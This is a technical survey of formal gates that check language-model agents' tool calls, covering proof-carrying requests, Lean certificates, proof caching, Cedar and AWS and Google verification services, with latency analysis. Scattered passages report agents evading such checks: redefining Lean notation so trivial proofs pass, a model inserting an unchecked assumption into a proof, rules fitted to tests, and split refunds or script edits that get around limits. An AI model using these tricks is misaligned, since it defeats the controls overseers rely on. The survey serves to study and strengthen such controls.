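When the gate blocks a call, the agent has to read the reason and decide what to do instead, which takes at least one more step of the language model. At 3.75 seconds per step, one retry takes as long as 6,250 checks at 0.6 ms each. If the gate blocks 1 percent of the 500 calls in the earlier example, the five retries add almost 19 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for all 500 checks.

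None of these papers directly measures the time for a retry, but the SOPBench results suggest that checking is a small part of the total delay. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task. At about 0.1 ms per check, that is enough time for about 1,400 checks, far more than an agent could need in a two-second task. Xiao and colleagues don't break down the added time, but extra model steps after a block probably account for some of it.

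A clear explanation can help an agent recover faster from a failed attempt. ContrAgent's message names the contract and, where possible, the missing step, for example that the agent must check the policy before it issues a refund. The agent would have needed that step anyway, so only the failed attempt is wasted. But in the healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90 to 83 percent because the agent did not try again after receiving the explanation.

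Needless blocks are worse, and a formal rule can cause many of them. All three τ²-bench policies forbid the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule at least once in 97 to 99 percent of the runs in which it reached the correct result. A gate that enforced the rule literally would have interrupted nearly every successful run, even though each check would still have taken about half a millisecond.

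Tests on recorded runs can't measure whether an agent would recover from a blocked call, or how long that would take. In the AgentDojo experiment, Xiao and colleagues replayed each run up to the first block, then counted the attack as stopped and the task as failed.

Soteria's shorter steps suggest that a well-placed block can save time overall. The results are more mixed on Toolathlon, a set of long office and file tasks, where Soteria increased the share of tasks completed within the rules but reduced the share completed overall. Without a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of the tasks, but only 11.6 percent without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent, all within the rules.

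The designer of such a gate would therefore gain little by making the check faster. Reducing it from 0.6 to 0.1 ms would save a quarter of a second over 500 calls, while preventing one unnecessary retry would save 15 times as much.

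## Proofs attached to requests, and reusing them

ContrAgent's checks take under a millisecond because its rules concern facts that are already in the log. Other requirements need a proof, and finding one can take seconds or hours. A gate can leave that search to the requester, who sends the proof with the request, so that the gate only has to check it. The requester still has to wait for the search, but the gate does little work. It doesn't matter how the requester found the proof or whether the requester is honest, because a wrong proof fails the check.

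George Necula introduced this arrangement in 1997 as proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. Two years later, Andrew Appel and Edward Felten applied it to access control.

### Doors and files

In access control, a proof combines signed statements called credentials. Suppose a professor has signed "members of my group may open my office" and trusts the group's secretary to keep the list of members. If the secretary has signed "Dana is a member", Dana's phone can combine these credentials into a proof that Dana may open the door. The lock only has to verify the signatures and a few steps of logic. Finding the proof can be much harder, because the phone may hold hundreds of credentials, and one that it needs may be on someone else's phone.

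Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2007) sped up this search in *Efficient Proving for Practical Distributed Access-Control Systems* and tested their method on policies in use at their university. Before any request arrives, their program combines chains of delegation, such as the one from the professor through the secretary to the members, into single steps and stores them. When Dana reaches the door, the program looks up the finished chain instead of searching for it again. A cache doesn't help if a required credential doesn't exist yet, because a person then has to decide whether to sign it.

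Files are a harder case than doors because a program may read the same file thousands of times. *A Proof-Carrying File System* (Garg and Pfenning, 2010) therefore separates the work into three stages. A search program finds the proof before the first access. A verifier then checks the proof, which takes on the order of milliseconds, and issues a signed token. The token records the user, the file, the permission and any conditions the proof depends on, such as a time limit or a label the file must still have. At each access, the file system checks only the token and its conditions, which takes on the order of microseconds.

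In an invented example, a proof check takes 5 ms and a token check takes 50 µs. Over 10,000 reads, checking the proof every time would take 50 seconds, while checking the token would take half a second. Garg and Pfenning proved that enforcement with tokens is correct, so the faster check doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### A proof for every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this arrangement to language-model agents. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent attaches a Lean proof to every tool call. A gate called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

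The proof has to establish two things for every state of the system that fits what the agent can see:

1. The world model covers this call, meaning that it lists at least one possible outcome.
2. Every state that can arise during or after the call satisfies the contract.

Without the first condition, the statement "every outcome is safe" would be true automatically for any call where the model listed no outcomes.

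The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that chose its own could prove something irrelevant. Even then, an agent that can change the notation could define a macro that turns the statement into "True", and a trivial proof would pass. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited notation changes in this way in a Lean submission system.

The method can be more permissive than a fixed rule. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros would keep the trip within budget but would reject nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which cost only 1,900 in total. With proofs, the agent can book the expensive night first and show that the total is still within the limit. The paper proves that, given the same information and world model, no safe gate can allow a call for which the required statement is false. But the Airlock also blocks safe calls if the agent can't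 find a proof, so how permissive it is in practice depends on the prover.

Ciliberto and colleagues leave measuring how long proof search and checking take to future work. They expect the agent to save time by reusing lemmas about its tools, such as a lemma that gives the maximum cost of a payment, including fees. Like the train's braking formula, such a lemma needs only one proof and then applies to many values.

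### Lean certificates for agent actions

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a simpler kind of proof on file operations. Each action has preconditions. A deletion might require that the file is in the agent's work folder, belongs to the user and is old enough, and that the agent hasn't reached its deletion limit. Lean can decide all of these by computation, so the agent doesn't have to find a proof. The program checks a postcondition after the action, which can detect an unexpected result but not prevent it. The certificates form a chain in which each step must start from the state where the previous one ended.

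The test inserted 18 unsafe actions into the runs of an agent based on GPT-5. The gate blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of the six permitted actions that delete or change files. Five of the six unsafe actions that got past the gate were deletions within the agent's limit of five. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and nobody had written an age requirement for moves. All six actions had valid proofs, but the specification didn't forbid them.

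An ordinary monitor could evaluate the same preconditions, but Lean also produces a certificate that an auditor can check later without access to the language model.

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie and Rashi (2026) propose a Lean check for financial agents. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system, translates a firm's rules into Lean offline, and a gate allows a trade only if Lean can prove that it follows them. Rashie and Rashi promise delays of microseconds, citing an average of 5 µs from Amazon's tests of the access-control language Cedar. That figure is the time to evaluate a request with an executable model written in Lean. It doesn't include finding or checking a proof, so it doesn't measure the proposed gate's delay.

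The word "proof" can also be misleading. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) uses it for a record of approvals and other evidence that lets someone review or replay an action. The record helps with accountability, but it contains no logical derivation to check.

### Finding, compiling and checking a proof

A Lean proof usually starts as a short script, which a person or a program has to find. Lean compiles the script into a complete proof by running its commands, some of which search for missing steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the complete proof. If the agent submits a script, the gate has to compile it, which adds to the delay, and has to run it in isolation because the commands come from an untrusted source. If the agent submits the complete proof, the gate only needs to run the kernel check.

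The gate must also check that the proof doesn't assume what it should establish. Lean lets authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and continue. Koomullil's program therefore lists all the assumptions behind a certificate and rejects any that aren't on an approved list.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues encountered the same problem while training language models to write programs with proofs (*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, 2026). In one episode, the model determined that it couldn't meet the specification and inserted an unchecked assumption. The verifier reported that everything was proved, but a separate audit found the assumption.

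Much of the delay in their system came from starting the software. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, has to load a Java runtime and another verification system each time it starts. When Ma and colleagues kept Nagini running between calls, the time per call fell by roughly a factor of ten. Start-up had therefore taken about 90 percent of the original time, and a faster solver could have shortened only the rest. They used Nagini to verify programs, not to check an agent's actions, but a gate that restarts its checker for every action would waste time in the same way.

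In *Isabelle Pool Server*, Ren and Li (2026) measured start-up time separately for the proof assistant Isabelle. Their server keeps several sessions running and lends them to clients. The next table compares their times with Koomullil's and with figures they cite for Kimina, a similar service for Lean.

| System | What the clock covered | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle Pool Server | getting a session that is already running | milliseconds | server with 128 GB of memory |
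| Isabelle Pool Server | getting a session after first building the library it needs | minutes | server with 128 GB of memory |
| Koomullil | building all 22 types of certificate, with Lean's mathematical library already compiled | about 10 s | 2024 laptop |
| Koomullil | one basic certificate | under 100 ms | 2024 laptop |
| Kimina | verifying whole proofs | about 20 proofs per second | 64 processor cores |

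The first two rows cover only the wait for a session, before any check of the client's own proof. Koomullil describes the laptop figures as orders of magnitude, not a benchmark.

Kimina finishes 20 proofs per second on 64 cores, or one every 0.05 seconds. If each proof occupies one core, it takes an average of 3.2 seconds. The 0.05-second figure matters to a training program that checks thousands of proofs in parallel, but an agent that needs one answer waits closer to 3.2 seconds.

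Running sessions take up memory even when idle. When memory runs short, the Isabelle server refuses new sessions to protect the existing ones. A gate built on such a server would then have to delay the action or block it.

*JURY-RL* (2026) describes a training method in which Lean verifies a language model's answers to mathematical questions. Without Lean, a training step takes about 100 seconds. Verifying the answers to 128 questions, which includes translating them into Lean and trying to prove them, adds about 200 seconds at first. The program stores every result, so the extra time per step shrinks toward zero as the same answers come up again.

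### What a cached proof depends on

A proof cache helps a gate only if requests repeat, and only if the program can tell when an old proof still applies. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete up to five backups, each more than 30 days old. The key under which the gate stores a proof must identify:

- the action with all its arguments, such as the exact file to delete
- the relevant state, such as the date of the file's last change and the number of deletions so far
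- the version of the policy, because someone may lower the limit from five to three
- the version of the world model, because an update may change what the delete command does.

If the cache key left out the number of deletions so far, the agent could reuse the proof for its first deletion to delete the same file again after someone restored it, even if the agent had since reached its deletion limit. But a key that included the state of the whole disk would change whenever any program saved a file, so the cache would almost never contain a match.

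The proof shows which facts are relevant, since it has to list them as assumptions. It can also cover a range of values. For example, a proof that a deletion is allowed "whenever the agent has deleted fewer than five files" applies to any count from zero to four, rather than only to a single count, such as two.

Some assumptions fail as time passes. A price quote may be valid for an hour, so a proof that relies on it must expire no later than the quote. A backup that is 31 days old will still meet a minimum-age rule tomorrow, so the cache can keep a proof of this until the file or the rules change. If the cache deletes every entry after ten minutes, it discards valid proofs and may still use an invalid one for up to ten minutes.

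The Airlock doesn't reuse its verdicts. Each accepted proof authorizes a single call, and an agent that wants to repeat the call has to submit a new request about the current state. The agent can often send the same script again instead of searching for a new proof, but the Airlock still has to check it.

### Storing a solver's answers

*Green* (Visser, Geldenhuys and Dwyer, 2012) is a cache for solver queries, built for program analysis, which sends solvers many similar queries. Before each query, Green removes conditions that don't affect the new part. It then renames the variables and puts the remaining conditions into a standard form. The queries "x > 5 and x < 9" and "b < 9 and b > 5" therefore lead to the same stored answer, even if they come from different programs.

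Such an answer never expires, because whether a formula has a solution doesn't change over time. The cache key doesn't need a policy version as long as the formula contains the complete rules and all relevant facts about the state. The gate still has to read the state and build the formula for every action, so the cache saves only the time spent solving it. If the gate builds the formula from an outdated reading, the answer will be correct for that formula but may be wrong for the current state. The gate shouldn't store a timeout as a permanent refusal, because the solver may succeed later with more time or a less busy processor.

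*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) caches a language model's verdicts instead. It first applies a set of rules to each tool call and asks the model to judge unclear cases. It stores each verdict under a hash of the conversation and the proposed action, and the entry expires after a set time. Exact matches should be rare within a session because an agent's conversation grows with every step, so AgentTrust also allows partial reuse. If less than 20 percent of the conversation has changed, and all the changes are at the end, the model reads only the new part and a summary of its previous verdict. This saves tokens but still requires a model call.

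A cached proof is as reliable as a new one while its assumptions hold, but a cached verdict may have been wrong from the start, and the cache then repeats the mistake at every match. The second method can also preserve an error, because the judge starts from its earlier conclusion. Nobody can list the assumptions a verdict depends on, either. The hash covers the conversation and the action but not, for instance, a file that another program has since changed.

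### Changes between the check and the action

Even a fresh proof can be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose the gate verifies that a file the agent wants to delete is in its work folder. Before the deletion starts, another program replaces the folder with a link to the company's archive. The path is the same and the proof was valid when checked, but the command now deletes a different file. Caching proofs makes this more likely, because the gap between check and use can grow from milliseconds to hours.

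A gate can prevent such changes by locking the relevant state until the action has finished, which works for a local file but rarely for a hotel's prices. The gate can also retest the changeable conditions just before the action, as Garg and Pfenning's file system does at every access. The retest must be part of the operation itself, or the conditions can still change in the shorter interval between the retest and the action.

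Ciliberto and colleagues instead require a proof that tolerates some change in the state. While the agent searches for a proof, the Airlock runs a series of control steps, in which it reads the state and corrects it if necessary. Each request specifies the reading it relies on and the number n of control steps that may follow that reading. The proof must show that the call is safe after any changes the world model permits during those steps. The Airlock rejects the call if more than n steps have passed since the reading or if the agent has made another call since then.

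Suppose the travel agent has already spent 1,050 euros and wants a room for 900, and the price can rise by up to 1 euro per control step. (These numbers are invented.) The proof must then establish

1,050 + 900 + n ≤ 2,000

so n can be at most 50. If a control step takes 0.1 seconds, the agent has five seconds to find the proof and get it checked. An agent that needs ten seconds can't book the room, although the family can afford it.

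### Hits, misses and the average delay

When a cache finds a valid entry, the lookup is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and someone has to find and check a new proof. The mean delay is

hit rate × time per hit + (1 − hit rate) × time per miss

Suppose a hit takes 2 ms and a miss 2 seconds:

| Hit rate | Mean delay | Delay of a miss | Total for 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 102 ms | 2 s | 51 s |
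| 99% | 22 ms | 2 s | 11 s |

Raising the hit rate from 95 to 99 percent cuts the mean time by almost four fifths, but every miss still takes 2 seconds. At either rate, the total delay would be small for a language-model agent that needs half an hour for its 500 steps. Even at 99 percent, a robot that needs 100 commands per second would have a two-second wait about once for every second of operation.

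Misses account for almost all of the mean time. With a hit rate of 95 percent, halving the time per hit would save only about 1 ms. If start-up takes 90 percent of the time for each miss, keeping the checker running cuts a miss to 200 ms and the mean to 12 ms. That mean is lower than it would be with a 99 percent hit rate and a checker that has to start up on every miss, and the longest wait falls to a tenth of its previous length.

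Misses also tend to come in groups, because a change to a company's policy invalidates every proof stored under the old version at once. If 50 agents then send requests at the same moment and a single checker needs 2 seconds for each, the last agent waits 100 seconds. For a planned change, engineers can avoid this by computing the most common proofs before the new policy takes effect, much as Bauer and colleagues prepared chains of delegation before anyone reached a door. For an urgent change, such as withdrawing access from a stolen account, the gate has to apply the new policy immediately, and the agents have to wait.

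## Proving access policies in advance in cloud services

A proof about an access policy covers every possible request until someone changes the policy, whereas a cached proof about one request helps only with similar requests. Cloud services therefore use a solver whenever someone writes or edits a policy, to prove properties such as "no stranger can read these files". A simple evaluator then applies the policy to each request. Ordinary requests don't have to wait for the solver, so it can take a tenth of a second or even half a minute.

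### From a policy to a formula

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, analyzes its customers' access policies with a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how it works. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain users certain actions on certain resources, such as files. A request succeeds if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. Zelkova turns this rule into a formula:

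(allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

Each part is a condition on the request's user, action, resource and circumstances, such as the network it comes from.

Zelkova uses SMT solvers to find out whether any request satisfies one policy's formula but not another's. For example, a university course might have two policies. The first lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The second lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The second policy allows every request that the first allows, but it also lets anyone who is neither a student nor an assistant read the answers and the class roster, which the first doesn't.

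Customers can state a requirement as a separate policy. For example, a university that wants its files readable only from its own network writes a policy that allows reads only from that network, and Zelkova checks that the real policy is no more permissive.

Wildcards in a policy's file names, as in "cs240/\*", make the problem PSPACE-complete. It is therefore at least as hard in theory as the satisfiability problem, but Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly selected questions within 160 ms. That time includes reading the policies, building the formula, solving it and writing out the answer. Zelkova ran on AWS Lambda, a service that runs programs on Amazon's servers. The paper doesn't report the processor or the slowest time.

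### What happens to slow queries

In 2018, AWS services ran Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. At ten million runs a day, the slowest 1 percent would be 100,000 runs.

Zelkova runs three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. In a sample of two million checks, Z3 finished first in 96 percent and CVC4 in almost 4 percent. Z3automata, AWS's extension of Z3, finished first only 525 times, but often on checks that the other two would never have finished. For example, any text that matches the pattern "ab\*b\*b\*b" also matches "a\*b\*b\*b", but neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine this. If no solver finishes in time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't handle, Zelkova returns "unknown".

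When a check returns "unknown", the service that requested it has to decide how to treat the result. AWS stops the solvers after 30 seconds, and its storage service S3 treats a folder whose check timed out as open to the public. A security feature called Block Public Access may then lock the folder. Treating the folder as public is the safe choice, but it can shut out the intended users even though nobody has changed the policy.

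AWS ran into this problem when it tested cvc5, the successor to CVC4. cvc5 answered some queries that CVC4 couldn't, but it timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. After AWS fixed the cause of these timeouts, cvc5 still took twice as long as CVC4 on many easy queries. This delay matters because a person who attaches a new policy has to wait for the result. AWS kept CVC4 and added cvc5 alongside it.

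According to Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, AWS uses solvers over a billion times a day, or about 11,600 times per second, including for large, hard queries about code and hardware. In June 2026, an AWS scientist gave a figure of a billion a day for S3 access management alone, according to *Visiting Armin Biere and Robert Jones* (2026), the SAtRes research group's report on the scientist's talk.

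One policy can generate many of these queries, which are not themselves access requests. AWS's Access Analyzer, for instance, tests combinations of conditions to list who can reach a resource. If a policy mentions two networks and two organizations, a request can come from either network or elsewhere, and from either organization or another one, which makes nine combinations. Ten conditions with three options each would make 59,049, though the program can skip many of them. The billion queries are good evidence that solvers can run reliably at this scale, but not that it would be practical to run one before each of a billion actions.

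### A language built for analysis

Zelkova has to work with a policy language that existed before it. AWS later designed a new language, Cedar, to be analyzable. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains what was left out of the language to make this possible. A Cedar policy has no general loops and can't change data. It can multiply a number by a constant but not by another variable, and it can search only by testing whether something belongs to a set or group.

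Groups still caused a difficulty because the formula must include the rule that a team can belong to another team but never to itself, even indirectly. Without this rule, the solver could return an impossible situation in which teams A and B belong to each other. Stating the rule for every team would require a quantifier that makes the problem undecidable, and solvers then time out or return "unknown". Cedar's compiler instead states the rule only for the users, teams and resources that the policy refers to, which are always finite in number.

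The resulting formulas are decidable, so an algorithm exists that always reaches an answer. The translation is also sound and complete, so a comparison of two policies misses no difference and raises no false alarm. Cutler and colleagues proved this on paper and were still working on a machine-checked proof. But decidability doesn't limit how long the solver takes, so a hard enough policy set could still exceed any practical time limit.

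### One policy through both stages

Cutler and colleagues use a to-do list application called TinyTodo as an example. One of its policies permits every user to create lists and to see which lists they own. Another forbids interns to create lists. Suppose a developer replaces both with a single policy that permits the two actions to everyone except interns. Let c stand for "the request is to create a list", g for "the request is to see one's own lists" and i for "the user is an intern". The two versions are

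old: (c or g) and not (c and i)

new: (c or g) and not i

The solver looks for values that make one formula true and the other false. It finds that the formulas differ when g and i are true and c is false. The analysis turns this into a concrete case in which Aaron, an intern, wants to see his own lists. The old policies let him, but the new one doesn't. If the developer limits the exception to creating lists, no such case remains, and the two versions are equivalent for any users and teams the application may ever have.

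None of this reasoning happens again at run time. When Aaron tries to create a list under the old policies, the evaluator selects the policies that could apply and tests each one against his request. One permits the request and one forbids it. A forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, so the evaluator denies the request. It also denies any request that no policy permits.

The next table compares the two stages for two other applications. The request times come from 100,000 random requests for each amount of data on an Amazon m5.4xlarge server, and exclude loading the data, parsing the policies and network traffic. The analysis times are medians of 50 runs on a 3 GHz Intel Xeon Platinum 8124M, each comparing an application's whole policy set before and after a correct rewrite.

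| Application | One request, median | One request, p99 | Analysis: building the formulas | Analysis: solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document sharing | 4–5 µs | under 10 µs | 16.4 ms | 28.9 ms |
| Code hosting | about 11 µs | under 20 µs | 27.1 ms | 33.8 ms |

TinyTodo's policies took the longest to analyze, at almost 120 ms in total. The paper gives no tail times for the analysis.

One analysis takes as long as evaluating several thousand requests. If the code-hosting application receives a million requests between two policy changes, evaluating them takes about 11 seconds in total. Repeating the analysis for every request would take 17 hours.

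Cedar's restrictions also speed up the evaluator. Its running time usually grows in proportion to the size of the policies, and at worst with the square of that size. Rego, a more expressive policy language, can take exponential time. When Cutler and colleagues raised the number of users, groups, documents and folders from 5 of each to 50, Rego's median time rose from 76 to 676 µs, while Cedar's rose from 4 to 5 µs. Much of Rego's increase came from working out indirect group membership, which Cedar's evaluator receives already computed.

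The evidence for the evaluator is weaker than the evidence for the analysis. AWS proved the evaluator's main properties, such as forbid overriding permit, for a model written in Lean. The production version is a separate program written in Rust, and AWS compares the two on random inputs. This testing has found nearly two dozen bugs.

A policy can also fail during evaluation, for example because it refers to information missing from the request. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the evaluator then ignores that policy. This is harmless for a permit policy, but can let a bad request through if the policy was meant to forbid it. Cedar's validator can rule out most of these errors before deployment if developers use it.

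### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

In December 2025, AWS extended this division of labor to AI agents. *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) presents AgentCore Policy as a set of controls outside the agent's own code. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, these controls run in a gateway between the agent and its tools, which blocks every call that no Cedar policy permits.

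The solver does its work earlier. If an administrator describes a rule in ordinary language, a language model drafts the Cedar policy. The validator then checks that the draft refers to real tools and arguments, and the solver looks for logical errors. When the administrator attaches policies to the gateway, the solver examines them all together, and the service rejects them if it finds a problem. AWS gives three examples:

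- A refund policy requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it never permits anything. The author meant "or".
- A discount policy covers orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100, so it permits every order.
- One policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The first policy therefore has no effect.

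The solver can also compare a policy before and after an edit. In another example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds the condition "and the order exceeds 200 units" to the exclusion. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the policy look stricter.

When the agent requests a list of its tools, the gateway leaves out those the policies would always deny. This could save more time than a faster evaluator would, because it prevents blocked calls and the retries that follow.

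The gateway can make a wrong decision if it receives false data. A customer's tier comes from a login token that the agent can't alter, but the agent supplies the order quantity. If a discount requires 50 units and the agent enters 50 for an order of 10, the policy permits the call. Cedar also doesn't keep a record of earlier calls. *Prove It, Part 3* (Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows a policy that forbids refunds above $500 without a manager's role. An agent could get around this policy by issuing two refunds of $300. A research monitor such as ContrAgent could track the earlier refund, but with Cedar the application would have to supply the running total.

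### Drafting rules and searching for ways around them

In early December 2026, AWS presented Greenlight, a service still in preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning flags conflicting rules and identifies paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a rule, the company's staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The service then deploys the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, where the agent can't change them.

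The search for paths can catch harmful combinations of permitted actions that checking calls one at a time would miss. Suppose an agent may not read the payroll database, but may edit a script that another program runs every night with access to that database. The agent could then get the data by editing the script and waiting for the nightly run. UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, which relays a report by Fortune, says that AWS vice president Shawn Bice aims to verify all combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model. The search can find the payroll problem only if that model includes the nightly run. None of these accounts describes the search algorithm.

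At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that an error rate of 0.1 percent per step leaves only about a 35 percent chance of success over 1,000 steps, ITWeb reports (the figure is 37 percent if errors are independent and each one ruins the job). He then said that the mathematics leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That can be true only once the rules are in logical form, because the language model that drafts them can misread a document. Greenlight also infers rules from past behavior, so human reviewers have to catch previously unnoticed bad habits, as well as misreadings, before they become approved rules.

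A gate also prevents only errors that break a rule, so an agent can still fail at its task by booking a permitted flight on the wrong day.

### Google's checks for rules that agents write

Google uses its Common Expression Language (CEL) for access and security rules, as do many other cloud systems. On August 18, 2026, Sean Huh of Google announced a framework that verifies such rules with Z3. According to the German report *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* (2026), Huh's reason is that AI agents now write and revise these rules and may fit a rule to the existing tests without making it correct for other inputs.

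In one of Google's examples, a rule allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production:

(production and port = 80) or (production and port = 443)

An agent shortens this to

production and port = 80 or port = 443

Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule also opens port 443 outside production, and the verifier reports this case. Developers can also state requirements that a whole set of rules must meet, such as that a non-administrator's request never succeeds without approval. The check can run automatically before a new version goes live. Once it is live, the ordinary CEL evaluator handles the requests.

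If a rule calls a function that the verifier can't interpret, the verifier returns "inconclusive" to avoid false alarms that would make developers lose trust in the tool. S3 treats a timeout as public access, which reflects the opposite priority. A team that lets inconclusive rules go live gets fewer interruptions but has no proof for those rules. The verifier also limits how far it explores nested data to reduce computation, and a bounded search generally proves nothing about cases beyond its bound.

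### Solving again for every response

AWS also sells Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which must reason at run time because they test whether a language model's answer agrees with a company's rules. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage chatbot that tells a customer with $30,000 to put toward a $350,000 house that they qualify for a conventional mortgage. Several language models independently translate this answer into values such as "down payment = 30,000". If their translations agree, an SMT solver checks the values against the rules. Here the down payment is 8.57 percent and the rule requires 20 percent, so the answer is invalid. If the translations disagree, the service reports the answer as ambiguous.

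Cedar can evaluate a tool call directly because the call has named arguments, but a chatbot's answer is free text, and the service has to translate it before the solver can start. Buliani and colleagues acknowledge that this adds latency but give no figure. Chunawala and colleagues write that the loop of checking and rewriting an answer takes "milliseconds", but they report no measurement. This is hard to believe, because each round needs several language-model calls for the translation, and a failed check needs another to rewrite the answer.

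In one benchmark, over 99 percent of the answers the service marked valid were correct. Buliani and colleagues don't say how many answers it marked valid. A service that marked 10 of 1,000 answers valid and the rest ambiguous could reach the same accuracy and be of little use.

The checks only report findings and don't block actions themselves, so the application has to decide what to do with the findings. The sample code from Chunawala and colleagues delivers an answer even when the service found nothing it could translate. It also acts only on the first finding, so the customer still gets the answer if the first is "valid" and the second is "invalid".

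In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS introduced a tool that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests. The tool saves work, but Huh's warning about rules fitted to their tests also applies to it.

### Which times the companies have published

| System | When the solver runs | Published solver time | Published time per request or response |
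|---|---|---|---|
| Zelkova | at policy changes and in regular audits | 99% of questions within 160 ms | not applicable |
| Cedar | at policy changes | 45–120 ms (medians) | 4–11 µs (medians) |
| AgentCore Policy | when someone writes or attaches a policy | none | none |
| Greenlight | before rules go live | none | none |
| Google's CEL framework | before rules go live | none | none |
| Automated Reasoning checks | at every response | none | none |

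AgentCore Policy uses Cedar, so evaluating a policy probably takes microseconds. But the agent also waits while its call travels to the gateway and the gateway gathers the data for the decision, and Cedar's published times exclude such steps. A total delay of 50 ms would hardly slow a language-model agent, but a company that wants to put the gateway in front of something faster would have to take its own measurements.

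Zelkova's 99 percent figure doesn't cover the slowest 1 percent of questions, which could take anywhere from 160 ms to the time limit. For the newer services, AWS hasn't published how often a language model's draft fails validation or misstates a rule, or what share of agent actions the gateway checks. AgentCore Policy covers only calls that pass through the gateway. Chunawala and colleagues advise customers to start in a mode that logs decisions without blocking anything, though it still adds the full delay.

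### What a proof about a policy leaves out

The solver proves that a policy meets a requirement, but someone has to choose the requirement. AWS, for example, had to define "not public." *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes a policy as non-public if it grants access only to a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users. Internet addresses don't fit this definition well, because a company's own network may have 65,536 of them, and counting each as a separate trusted party can make a private folder look public. The definition can also miss mistakes. If an administrator mistypes a partner's account number, the policy grants access to one stranger instead of one partner and still counts as non-public.

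Access Analyzer deals with part of this problem by giving customers a list of who has access, so they can judge whether each entry is intended without first writing a requirement. A person who would never have thought to forbid a particular account may still see it on the list and recognize that it shouldn't have access.

The effects of a permitted action are harder to verify because Cedar's formulas describe users, tools and arguments, but not what a tool does. The solver can prove that an agent never calls the delete command on a customer's files. But if the same policy lets the agent write to those files, the agent can replace each one with an empty file, and every call will pass the check within microseconds.
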